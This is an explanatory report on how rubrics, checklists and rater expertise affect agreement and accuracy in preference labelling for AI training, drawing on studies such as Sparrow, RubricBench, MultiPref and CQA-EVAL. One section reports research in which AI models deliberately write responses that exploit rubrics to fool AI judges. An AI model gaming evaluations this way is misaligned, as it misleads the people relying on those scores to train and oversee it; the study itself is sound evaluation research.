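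To compare specific rules with a general one, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with a version of the model that had not been through this training. Two people judged each conversation on each rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. Alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) for whether the model had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for whether it had broken the general rule. For the higher figure, the researchers merged the answers about all the specific rules, so each verdict used more judgements than a verdict on the general rule. This may explain part of the gap.

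Listing the rules was not enough to make raters think of them. Some raters were asked to get the model to say something harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. They were still less likely to elicit financial advice than raters who were asked to break the rule against it.

The specific rules also made the labels more useful for training. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same conversations to detect whether the model had broken any rule. One received the text of each rule and checked the rules separately, while the other made one overall prediction. Given a pair of conversations, only one of which broke a rule, the rule-by-rule classifier picked out that conversation 85% of the time and the general one 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

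*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measured how often people agreed when judging one rule at a time. For each of 90 responses, two people decided whether it was an example of a particular violation. They agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). The study had no group with vaguer instructions, so it can't show how much the specific questions helped.

Rules for doubtful cases may also help. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), raters coded the basis on which an AI model responded to disagreement, such as principle or capitulation, with a kappa of 0.52. Kappa rose to 0.74 after the researchers required raters to support a principled basis with an exact quotation, made capitulation the default when the basis was ambiguous, and added a code for cases between capitulation and a mixed basis.

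The new rules probably don't explain all of the rise in agreement. Kappa also rose for the study's two other qualities, which the new rules didn't cover, from 0.71 to 0.78 and from 0.68 to 0.81. Practice may have helped. A default also raises agreement whether or not it is right. If most of the ambiguous cases were principled, raters who followed the rule would agree on the wrong code.

### When every rater follows the wrong rule

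Two raters who are both highly accurate must agree on most pairs. If each chooses the correct response on 92 of 100 pairs, they must agree on at least 84. If each is right on only 61, they could agree on anywhere from 22 to all 100.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on the rules. Two people with experience in evaluating language models judged 100 random pairs from *RubricBench*, using both the experts' checklists and checklists written by Gemini, Google's AI model. Gemini also judged the pairs with both kinds of checklist. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's human preference label:

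| Judge | Expert-written checklists | Model-written checklists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for 61% is about 51% to 70%, so people using the model-written checklists may have done little better than guessing. The researchers report accuracy but not how often the two people agreed with each other.

The test did not include people judging without a checklist, so the model-written checklists may have improved judgments a little, had no effect or made them worse. *RubricBench* is also weighted toward difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded, so the gap between the two kinds of checklist may well be smaller on ordinary pairs.

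One prompt in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The expert checklist requires the response to ask for the missing rate, while the model-written checklist rewards an accurate calculation. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates the savings. Careful raters will all choose the first response if they follow the expert checklist and the second if they follow the model-written one. A designer could reasonably prefer a third rule, which rewards a calculation if the response states its assumption and invites the user to correct it.

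A wrong rule can push accuracy well below chance. On the safety prompts in *RubricBench*, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with checklists it had written itself and 91.3% with the experts' checklists. In an example from the paper, a user requests sexualised content about a real person. Under the model-written checklist, a response must supply the requested details, so a refusal fails. The checklists were not the only cause, since two other AI models were right on only about a third of the safety pairs with no checklist.

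Automatic checklists often miss what experts consider essential. TICK, a method that Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in 2024, has an AI model turn each prompt into a list of yes/no questions. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared these lists with the experts', they found that TICK covered 26.3% of the experts' items and that 74.1% of TICK's items matched none of them. The matching was strict, so a broader version of an expert's question counted as a miss. Even so, every AI judge in their main comparison did 22 to 28 percentage points better with expert checklists than with its own.

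### Following the wording but not the purpose

A response can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. If a rule requires a response to cite a source, one with an irrelevant citation passes, and training on that rule can encourage irrelevant citations.

Roy and colleagues looked for such loopholes in rubrics for AI judges. For each criterion, an AI model wrote 500 responses intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. An AI judge scored them from 0 to 10. Another model, which could not see the scores, decided whether the high-scoring responses were real exploits. The "fool rate" is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 and were real exploits.

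Agreement among AI judges is a poor guide to how easily a rubric can be exploited. Two rubrics for Anthropic's 2022 preference data produced almost the same agreement, with alphas of 0.805 and 0.811, but their fool rates were 68.7% and 29.5%. Across four datasets, the rubric with the lowest agreement (0.319) also had the lowest fool rate (29.7%). That does not make it a good rubric, since on one dataset an average of only 3% of its criteria applied to any given prompt.

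More specific rules are not always safer. Roy and colleagues found that their own rubrics were initially easier to exploit than some vaguer ones, and suggest that precise criteria gave the attacking model a precise target. They then edited the criteria, for example by stating when a criterion applies, listing things that earn no credit, or capping the score for a response with a serious fault. These edits reduced the average fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed alpha (0.531 to 0.519). Stricter edits reduced the fool rate to 29.9% but lowered alpha to 0.488.

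The fool rates are approximate because a majority of three people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model identified. People might also notice tricks that fool an AI judge, or fall for different ones.

### How rules fail

Different faults in a set of rules leave different traces in the labels, provided that raters record their answers to each question as well as the final label:

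| Fault | What the designer sees | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Many pairs reach the free choice at the end, or raters' comments mention something the rules omit | Add a question or a general catch-all |
| Vague term | Raters disagree on one question much more than on the others | Replace it with something observable, or add borderline examples |
| Conflict | Raters give the same answers but choose opposite responses | State which rule comes first |
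| Too many items | Raters skip questions, rush the later ones or give nearly the same answer to all of them | Remove or combine items, or divide them among raters |
| Answers that follow an overall impression | The preferred response gets a "yes" on nearly everything, even when the facts say otherwise | Have raters answer the questions before choosing a winner |

Gaps in a set of rules are hard to find because raters may agree perfectly that a bad response breaks no rule. Sparrow's developers found some by keeping a general rule against harm alongside the specific ones. At least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted the general rule contained a harm that no specific rule covered, and all of these harms involved misinformation or dangerous information. Raters agreed less about the general rule, but the harms it revealed are a good reason to keep one broad question even in a detailed procedure.

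Raters can disagree about vague requirements even after extensive training. Sparrow's raters completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks but still disagreed about some conversations, partly because some requirements were ambiguous. Vague requirements can also lead raters or AI judges to approve bad responses. Roy and colleagues give the example of a company whose customers have 30 days to return electronics. If the rubric only asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, a judge may give a high score to a fluent response that says 60 days. Asking whether the response states the same return period as the policy would catch the mistake.

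Conflicts can also arise between separate labelling tasks. Sparrow's training combined labels about rule-breaking with ordinary preference labels, and many of the preference raters had never done the rule-breaking task. Glaese and colleagues warn that these raters may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke the rules. Training would then have both rewarded and penalised the same behaviour.

The right number of items depends on how much attention each one needs. A rater who answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, will get all the answers right for 77% of responses with five questions but only 36% with 20. Sparrow's researchers limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue. But cutting useful items can make judgments less accurate. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 75.4% of the pairs in *RubricBench* when given two items chosen at random from the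 experts' checklists, compared with 85.3% with eight. An AI judge doesn't get tired, so the best length for human raters may be shorter.

When raters pick a winner first and then fill in the checklist to match, their answers look orderly but contain little information. A question with a verifiable answer can expose this halo effect. For example, software can count the words in the party notes. If raters who prefer B often say that B keeps to the word limit, while raters who prefer A say that it doesn't, their overall preference is probably influencing their answers.

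### Auditing and correcting the rules

The best argument for explicit rules is that developers can correct them after the labelling is finished. If a developer decides that the word limit should come before the requested content, software can recalculate the labels from the raters' existing answers. Labels change only where question 1 does not separate the responses and questions 2 and 3 favour different ones. If that describes 60 pairs out of 1,000, the other 940 labels stay the same and nobody has to reread a response. If raters had given only one overall verdict per pair, the developer would not know which labels depended on length and might have to collect all 1,000 again.

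Many projects lose this advantage because they store only the final label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guidelines they relied on, and proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label. Developers could then find every label that depended on a faulty rule, and auditors could check whether raters had applied the rule correctly.

Overall impressions can be inspected to some extent. JudgmentBench measured the influence of length, but only by collecting new judgements. Checklist answers would have made some influences easier to see, but they can't reveal an influence that raters don't notice or that no question covers. To find those influences, a designer needs test pairs with a known difference, such as two notes with the same content but different lengths.

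## Novice and expert raters

Some checklist questions, such as whether a dose is correct, need a rater who knows the subject. Experts also have their own opinions about what makes a good answer, so hiring them can make labels more accurate but less consistent.

### What "expert" can mean

The word "expert" can refer to subject knowledge, experience of rating or training on a particular rubric, and a rater can have one without the others. A pharmacist, for example, may know a lot about medicines but never have compared two AI responses.

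| Kind of expertise | What it helps a rater do | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Detect errors and notice important points that the rubric doesn't list | How much weight each point deserves |
| Experience of rating | Use a scale steadily and recognise common faults | Facts about the subject, and whether habits from earlier projects suit this one |
| Training on this rubric | Understand its terms and handle doubtful cases as the designer intended | Whether the rubric itself is right |

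Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One response says yes. The other says to avoid it because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A pharmacist will reject the first response, but a novice may prefer it for its reassuring tone.

Now suppose both responses warn against ibuprofen and suggest paracetamol, but only one adds that regular use of paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin. One pharmacist might consider this warning essential, while another might find it unnecessary for a single headache. Two novices might agree on the shorter response because neither knows whether the warning matters.

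### More accurate but less consistent

This can affect a whole project. In a larger invented example, raters independently compare 100 pairs of responses about medicines. In 30 pairs, the better-written response contains a dangerous error that only pharmacists recognise. In the other 70, both responses are accurate and the choice depends on what the rater values. Novices choose the better-written response 90% of the time in both groups.

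| | Novices | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting a dangerous error | 10% | 95% |
| Agreement on the 30 pairs with an error | 82% | 90.5% |
| Agreement on the other 70 pairs | 82% | 55% |
| Agreement on all 100 pairs | 82% | 66% |

A designer who kept the more consistent group would keep the novices, who each approve about 27 of the 30 dangerous answers. Adding more novices would make the labels worse, because a majority of five would reject a dangerous answer less than 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for a single novice.

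The pharmacists can combine high accuracy with low agreement only because most of the pairs have no single correct label.

### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

The MultiPref dataset (Miranda et al., 2024) allows a direct comparison of novice and expert raters because both groups judged the same responses. Two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) reports that the dataset includes 227 workers of differing expertise. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes the experts as screened subject specialists, in contrast to ordinary crowdworkers.

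The dataset's creators assumed that raters within each group did not vary. Jha tested this assumption and then compared the groups. With only two raters in a group, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the main comparison uses the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The two experts gave different labels | 50.1% of all 10,461 pairs |
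| Both groups were unanimous | 27.6% of all pairs (2,885) |
| The unanimous groups gave different labels | 23.6% of the 2,885 |
| The unanimous groups chose opposite winners | 9.2% of the 2,885 |

In the remaining 14.4% of the 2,885 pairs, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

The 50.1% agreement rate between experts limits how accurate they can be, because at most one of two experts who disagree can be right. Even if both were right whenever they agreed, and one was right whenever they disagreed, their average accuracy would be only about 75%. A developer who wants one correct label per pair therefore can't assume that a single expert's label is correct.

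Jha does not publish the crowdworkers' overall rate of disagreement, but the published figures imply that it was at least 22%. The experts agreed on about 5,220 pairs. The crowdworkers agreed on 2,885 of these and split on the rest, about 45%. The minimum of 22% assumes that the crowdworkers agreed on all the pairs that divided the experts.

Another of Jha's results implies that the crowdworkers split on at most 60% of pairs. When every split within a group counts as a tie, the two groups' labels differ on 41.2% of all pairs, or about 4,310. Both groups were unanimous on about 681 of these, and only the experts were unanimous on at most 2,335. The remaining pairs, at least 1,294, must be ones on which only the crowdworkers were unanimous. Adding all the pairs on which both groups were unanimous brings the crowdworkers' total to at least 4,179 unanimous pairs.

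Pairs that divide one group probably tend to divide the other too. If so, the crowdworkers' overall rate is between 45% and 60%, fairly close to the experts' 50.1%. MultiPref therefore shows that experts often disagree with each other, but not that they disagree more often than crowdworkers do.

Subject matter may explain some of the variation between projects. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35). Raw agreement was lower in MultiPref, at 49.9%, but its raters could also choose a tie. The gap is smaller in Randolph's kappa, which allows for the number of options and is about 0.25 for MultiPref's experts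 and 0.43 for the experts who compared reports.

### What a difference between the groups can show

Two groups with identical views and ordinary human error could produce a figure similar to the 9.2% of opposite winners, so that figure does not by itself show an effect of expertise. If there were no ties and every rater independently chose the better response 80% of the time, both groups would be unanimous on 46% of pairs, and they would choose opposite winners on 11% of those.

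To isolate the effect of expertise, a researcher would need at least four experts per pair. The researcher could then split them into two groups of two and check whether experts differ from crowdworkers more than the two expert groups differ from each other. MultiPref has too few labels per pair for this.

A second dataset in Jha's study gives another reason for caution. On 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups had a claim to expertise, but they disagreed about as often as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref.

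Nobody checked the labels against an independent standard, so these figures don't show which group was right. For many pairs there may be no such standard. Few of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref involved errors. About 10% involved the level of complexity. In one case, a user wanted an explanation of the term "Schrödinger's cat" after overhearing it. One response discussed a problem with the Copenhagen interpretation, and the other described the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A physicist might well prefer the more precise account, even if the user would understand the other one better.

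Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models that produced MultiPref's responses in the same order, because many of the differences on individual pairs cancelled out. But the models' win rates still shifted by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points between the groups. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten evenly spaced models, at least one would change position 86% of the time. This estimate assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which is hard to check with six models.

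A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it doesn't benefit from this cancelling in the same way. The choice of raters can also affect how good an AI judge appears. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha first attributed this gap to noise in the labels, but withdrew that explanation when the more consistent judges showed a smaller gap.

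*Whose Gold?* is a single-author preprint, and Jha plans to release the code only once a venue accepts the paper. The study still needs an independent check, and other researchers can check the main counts because they come from a public dataset.

### Creative writing

Experts sometimes agree with each other much more than novices do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of short literary excerpts. In each pair, a trained writer had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, both in the style of the same established author. Readers chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style, and could not choose a tie.

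Some AI excerpts came from models given only instructions and examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had also fine-tuned (trained further) on the author's complete works.

| Readers and AI method | AI chosen for quality | Kappa for quality | AI chosen for style | Kappa for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, instructions only | 27% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.58 |
| General readers, instructions only | 57% | 0.08 | 51% | 0.10 |
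| Trained writers, fine-tuned | 58% | 0.67 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, fine-tuned | 70% | 0.12 | 80% | 0.26 |

(The study reports the percentages for fine-tuned models. The others follow from its odds ratios.)

With instructions only, the trained writers usually preferred the human excerpt for quality, while general readers more often preferred the AI's. The general readers hardly agreed with each other, but their labels still contained some signal. If each reader independently chooses the AI excerpt 57% of the time, two readers will agree on only 51% of pairs, but the majority of a large enough group will reliably favour the AI. Collecting more labels from general readers would therefore measure their taste more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the result closer to the taste of trained writers.

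The trained writers favoured the human text more often in their majority votes than in their individual choices. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related paper, reports that experts' majority votes favoured the human text for quality in 82.7% of comparisons with AI text written from instructions and examples. That is consistent with an individual rate of 73%, because if three readers each independently choose the human excerpt 73% of the time, their majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

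Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the trained writers tended to reject excerpts that AI-detection software flagged, but general readers did not penalise them. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the trained writers' penalty. Fine-tuning made nearly all the AI excerpts undetectable by the software and largely removed the penalty.

This fits the idea that experts notice faults that other readers miss, but it could also reflect a professional distaste for a recognisable AI style. The trained readers came from the group that wrote the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, and they may have acquired similar tastes from similar writing programmes. High agreement can come from shared training as well as from a shared perception of quality.

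*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found similar conflicts across earlier studies, in which ordinary readers often favoured AI writing and literary experts favoured professional writers. In the paper's own analysis, the group made up mostly of lay readers prioritised rich language and accessible text. A publisher choosing work for a literary magazine might reasonably use trained writers as raters, while a company making light fiction for a general audience might use its expected readers. Asking experts to predict what that audience will like is a different task from asking for their own preferences, which may be a poor guide to the audience's.

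### Finding opinions in restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of labeller on German restaurant reviews. The tasks had written rules and differed in difficulty, although they did not involve preference labels. In the simpler task, labellers recorded whether a sentence expressed an opinion about food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general, and whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the subject of the opinion.

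Three crowdworkers or three students labelled each training sentence, and the majority's labels went into the dataset. An AI model labelled the same sentences five times. The experts were people with experience in this kind of sentiment labelling, not food critics or chefs. One expert reviewed existing labels for the training sentences, and two others labelled a separate set of test sentences.

The table gives agreement as an F1 score, which falls when one labeller records something that the other doesn't. The last two columns use F1 to measure the accuracy of a Llama model trained on each group's labels. A perfect score is 100.

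| Who labelled | Agreement, simpler task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, simpler task | Trained model, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| AI model | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Experts | 87.2 | 72.2 | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Expertise made little difference to the trained model on the simpler task, where the four results were within two points of each other. On the harder task, the results for experts and crowdworkers differed by six points. Crowdworkers often marked too many words, marked fragments or split one phrase into several labels. However, Donhauser and colleagues found significant differences for only some of the methods they trained.

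Agreement did not predict which labels would train the best model. The students agreed least on the simpler task, mainly because two of them misread the guidelines and recorded a neutral opinion about every category that a sentence didn't mention. The scores suggest that these two worked on different batches, so the other two students on each batch could outvote them. The final labels were therefore better than the low agreement suggests. The researchers then added a warning to the crowdworkers' interface, so better instructions may explain part of their higher agreement.

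The AI model's near-perfect agreement measures how often one model gave the same answer when it received the same instructions and examples. This is closer to test-retest reliability than to agreement between independent raters, so a consistent misunderstanding would raise the score.

The experts also had an advantage in this test. People with the same kind of experience wrote the test labels, and the expert who reviewed the training labels used the updated guidelines. A model trained on those labels could score higher by learning the experts' conventions about which words to mark, even if another convention were just as useful.

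### Comparing Swedish expressions

In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina, 2022), the "non-experts" were people who had learned Swedish as a second or foreign language. The experts were teachers, assessors and researchers of Swedish. Three of the experts also worked with the CEFR, a European scale of language ability with six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2.

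The participants judged 180 Swedish expressions in three sets of 60. They saw four expressions at a time and chose the easiest and the hardest to understand. These two choices settle five of the six comparisons between the four. The researchers averaged the results to rank the expressions in each set by difficulty.

| Groups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Learners and general experts | 0.92 to 0.95 |
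| Learners and CEFR experts | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| General experts and CEFR experts | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The three CEFR experts also assigned a level to each expression directly. All three gave the same level to only 13% to 22% of the expressions in each set. If a difference of one level counts as agreement, the figures rise to between 58% and 65%. The experts agreed much more on which expressions were harder than on the boundaries between levels.

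The experts' direct labels also sometimes conflicted with their own comparisons. For one expert, the rankings from labels and from comparisons correlated at about 0.9 in every set, but for another they correlated at only 0.52 in one set.

Alfter and colleagues conclude that non-experts can perform on par with experts when they compare expressions. This conclusion is convincing for group rankings of this kind, but it doesn't show that a single learner is as reliable as a single teacher, because each ranking combines many judgements. The learners also differed from ordinary novices because they had experienced the difficulty of Swedish themselves, and their evidence about it may be as good as a teacher's.

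Comparison was also slower. The CEFR experts took 15 to 90 minutes to assign levels to a set of 60 expressions, but 117 to 327 minutes to work through the comparisons.

Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sims and colleagues as evidence that novice and experienced raters can be about equally reliable and valid when they make comparisons. In JudgmentBench, comparison outperformed rubric scoring at every level of legal experience, though all the raters were lawyers. Comparison seems to make knowing a scale less important, but it can't replace knowledge of the subject. For example, a novice can compare the two answers about warfarin as easily as a pharmacist can and still choose the dangerous one.

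### Do rules and anchors help novices more?

A detailed rubric should help novices more than experts. A reference answer gives novices facts that experts already know, rules give them a standard if they don't have one, and examples show them what the terms mean. Experts have less to gain from this help and may resist a rule that conflicts with their professional judgement.

A rule can also help experts more than novices. Novices who follow the same obvious cue may already agree, so a rule can't raise their agreement much. Experts who notice more and weigh it differently have more disagreements to resolve. In the invented medicine example, a rule specifying which warnings to prefer might raise the pharmacists' agreement on the 70 accurate pairs from 55% to 80%. The novices, who already agree on 82%, might gain nothing if they can't recognise the relevant warnings. Whether a rule helps novices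 more therefore depends on whether they lack a standard or the knowledge to apply it.

Evidence about instructions for crowdworkers is mixed. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) had workers rate screenshots of 135 real tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task received three ratings. The average scores out of five were 4.25 for vocabulary, 4.07 for logical order and 3.99 for how clearly the task specified the data required. Workers were less confident that they could answer correctly (3.60). Ratings of how clearly the data were specified accounted for about half the variation in this confidence, although confidence is not the same as accuracy.

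Wu and Quinn then varied the instructions for a single task to test specific advice, such as defining each input or including examples. They conclude that following the advice can affect results, but that workers cope with flawed instructions better than many people believe. The study had no subject experts, so it can't show who benefits most from detailed instructions. Workers may also cope well with a badly explained everyday task because they can guess what the requester wants, whereas they can't guess a drug interaction in the same way.

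The restaurant study shows that a novice can misread detailed guidelines even with an instructional video. The researchers responded with a specific warning, which suggests an inexpensive remedy. A short practice round with sentences that leave some categories unmentioned would probably have exposed the mistake before it reached the dataset.

Studies of how raters' experience affects their marking of students' work have had inconsistent results. Alfter and colleagues cite one study in which experienced raters marked more strictly than others and another in which they were more lenient. They also cite a review that found that the effect of a rater's background depended on whether the scale was holistic or analytic. This supports the idea that rubric design and expertise can interact, but it doesn't show which rubric suits novices best. The experiment with example scripts for English exams,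 described earlier, doesn't show this either, because it varied the examples and not the markers' expertise.

No published experiment on preference labeling appears to have varied both the rubric and the raters' subject expertise. The claim that rules or anchors help novices more than experts is therefore an inference from separate studies of instructions, examples and expertise. Those studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing their gains can't establish the claim.

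A direct test would need four groups:

| | Brief instructions | Detailed rules and reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Experts | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All the groups would judge the same pairs. For novices and experts separately, the researcher would subtract accuracy with brief instructions from accuracy with detailed ones, then compare the two gains. If novices rose from 60% to 80% and experts from 85% to 90%, the detailed instructions would have raised novices' accuracy by 15 points more than experts'. The correct labels would have to come from verified facts or planted errors, since using the experts' own opinions as the standard would favour the experts.

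Such a test needs many labels. With accuracy around 75% and 200 independent labels per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the gains is about ±12 percentage points. Reducing it to ±5 points takes about 1,150 labels per group. Using the same pairs in every group can reduce the number of labels needed somewhat, but repeated labels from the same few raters can increase it. Testing rules and reference answers separately would also be useful, because testing them only together wouldn't show which one helped.

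### Dividing the work

Experts are most useful where a novice would make a mistake without noticing it. For many other judgements, they add expense or apply their own taste when someone else's should count.

| What the rater must judge | Who should judge it | Useful support |
|---|---|---|
| Word limits and missing items | Novices, or software where possible | A checklist |
| Facts that have a known answer | Novices | A reference answer that an expert has checked |
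| Specialist reasoning or advice | Subject experts | Rules about priorities, and a request for reasons |
| Important points missing from the rubric | Subject experts on a sample | An open question about what else matters |
| Clarity for a general reader | People like the intended reader | A description of who is asking and why |
| Literary or artistic taste | The audience whose taste matters | Separate results for experts and the general public |

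Labeling prices vary too much for a general rule, but the restaurant study gives a rough idea of the low end. Crowdworkers earned £9 an hour, and three labels for one short sentence cost about £0.41 including fees. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that labeling a sentence would cost at most $0.0025 with an AI model running on the researchers' own machines and about $0.36 with a commercial model such as GPT-5.2 Pro. They give no price for expert labels. Comparing two long responses about medicine would take longer and cost more with any type of rater.

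Suppose a novice label costs £1 and an expert label £10. One expert label for each of 1,000 pairs would cost £10,000. If only 200 pairs need specialist knowledge, experts could judge those for £2,000 and novices the other 800 for £800. Experts could then check a random 80 of the novices' pairs for another £800, bringing the total to £3,600.

If the experts find serious errors that the novices missed in 4 of the 80 pairs, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 12%, or roughly 16 to 98 of the 800 pairs. The designer can then decide whether to accept that rate or have experts judge more of the pairs. When an expert rejects a novice's choice, the expert should record whether the reason was a factual error, a misapplied rule or a difference in taste. Only factual errors and misapplied rules count as mistakes, and a new rule or reference answer may prevent similar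 ones.

Sending experts only the pairs on which novices disagree would be risky. In the medicine example, the novices usually agreed on the dangerous answer, so most of the errors would never reach a pharmacist. Selecting pairs by topic is safer. Questions about medicines, legal deadlines or structural loads can go to experts automatically, even when the novices all choose the same response.

Experts who check labels should record their own choice before they see the existing label, just as raters who receive model suggestions should choose before they see the suggestion. In the restaurant study, the expert reviewed existing labels, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and removing 10. The review was quick, but the 93% acceptance rate is not an independent measure of accuracy, because the existing labels may have influenced the expert, who had also helped to prepare the original dataset.

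Some pairs should also go to two experts. If experts disagree about a fact, they can look it up or explain their reasoning to each other. If they agree on the facts but weigh them differently, the designer has to choose a rule or keep both opinions. A third expert could break the tie, but the result might then depend mainly on which expert happened to be available. (Physicians disagree often enough for this to matter in medical projects, and methods for combining several raters' labels need a separate choice.)

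Experts can often contribute more by writing the rules than by applying them to every pair of responses. In the small test from *RubricBench*, people judged pairs far more accurately with expert-written checklists than with model-written ones. These raters had experience evaluating language models, so novices might do worse. Still, a pharmacist who writes a reference answer to a question about warfarin and ibuprofen can help novices judge many responses to it, as long as the novices send the pharmacist anything the reference doesn't cover.

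## How the effect of explicit rules changes with the type of task

Consider again the two accurate answers to the user who takes warfarin, of which only the longer one mentions the interaction with paracetamol. Four raters could choose the shorter answer for four different reasons:

| Source of disagreement | Why the rater chose the shorter answer | What might change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Skipped the last sentence or pressed the wrong button | A second look |
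| Different reading of the rubric | Took "complete" to mean answering the question, not covering every related risk | A rule that defines "complete" |
| Missing knowledge | Didn't know that the interaction is real and took the warning for padding | A reference answer, or an expert rater |
| Different values or tastes | Knew about the interaction but thought the warning would needlessly worry someone with one headache | Only an instruction that overrides the rater's view |

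All four labels look the same in the dataset. Explicit rules mainly affect differences in how raters interpret the task. A checklist may also prevent some slips, and a rule can make up for a rater's missing knowledge if it states the relevant fact.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide disagreement slightly differently. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They list error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity as sources of problems, and argue that problems which look alike in the labels often need different remedies. Adding a rule for every disagreement will therefore not work on some tasks.

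### An illustration with invented variances

Suppose raters score how much better one response is than another. Their scores vary partly because the pairs really differ and partly because of the raters. In this illustration every rater knows the subject equally well, so missing knowledge plays no part. All the variances are invented:

| Part of the variance | Factual task, no rules | Factual task, rules | Judgement-based task, no rules | Judgement-based task, rules |
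|---|---|---|---|---|
| True differences between items | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Different readings | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Different values | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slips | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Reliability is the variance from true differences divided by the total variance, as in the intraclass correlation. The rules remove five sixths of the variance from different readings in both tasks, yet reliability rises by 0.17 in the factual task and by only 0.04 in the judgement-based one. Even rules that left no room for different readings would raise it only to 0.71 and 0.45, respectively.

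Explicit rules lower costs by reducing the number of raters whose scores the designer has to average. To reach a reliability of 0.80 on the factual task, the designer needs four raters per pair without rules and two with them. On the judgement-based task, the designer needs six without rules and five with them.

A designer can raise agreement much further by telling raters to set their own values aside. Suppose the rubric for the judgement-based task says to prefer the shorter response whenever both answer the question, and this cuts the variance due to raters' values from 0.9 to 0.1. If nothing else changes, reliability rises to 0.69. However, the scores now measure how well each response fits the designer's rule about length instead of which response the raters would have preferred. Having raters follow a rule instead of their own values is probably why detailed guidelines raised agreement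 so much in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech, a subject where people's values differ a great deal.

The term "true differences" also has a weaker meaning in a judgement-based task. For a dosage, it refers to how close each response comes to the right dose. For the two necklace answers, it can only refer to the part of their preferences that raters share, and a different group of raters might agree less or share a different preference.

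### Correctness, relevance and risk in medical answers

Some qualities of a medical answer are more factual than others, so having the same raters judge several qualities of the same answers can show how the type of judgement matters. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of patient care experience to judge 300 answers to 100 real patient questions in *CQA-EVAL*. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three of the six physicians rated each answer on whether it was correct, whether it was relevant to the question and whether it communicated risks.

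The physicians worked in two ways. In one, they rated the whole answer on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". In the other, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences one at a time, with the rest of the answer in view. They alternated between blocks of each kind and had definitions, criteria and examples for both. The researchers merged the five points into three before calculating Randolph's kappa:

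| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence (two ways of counting) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

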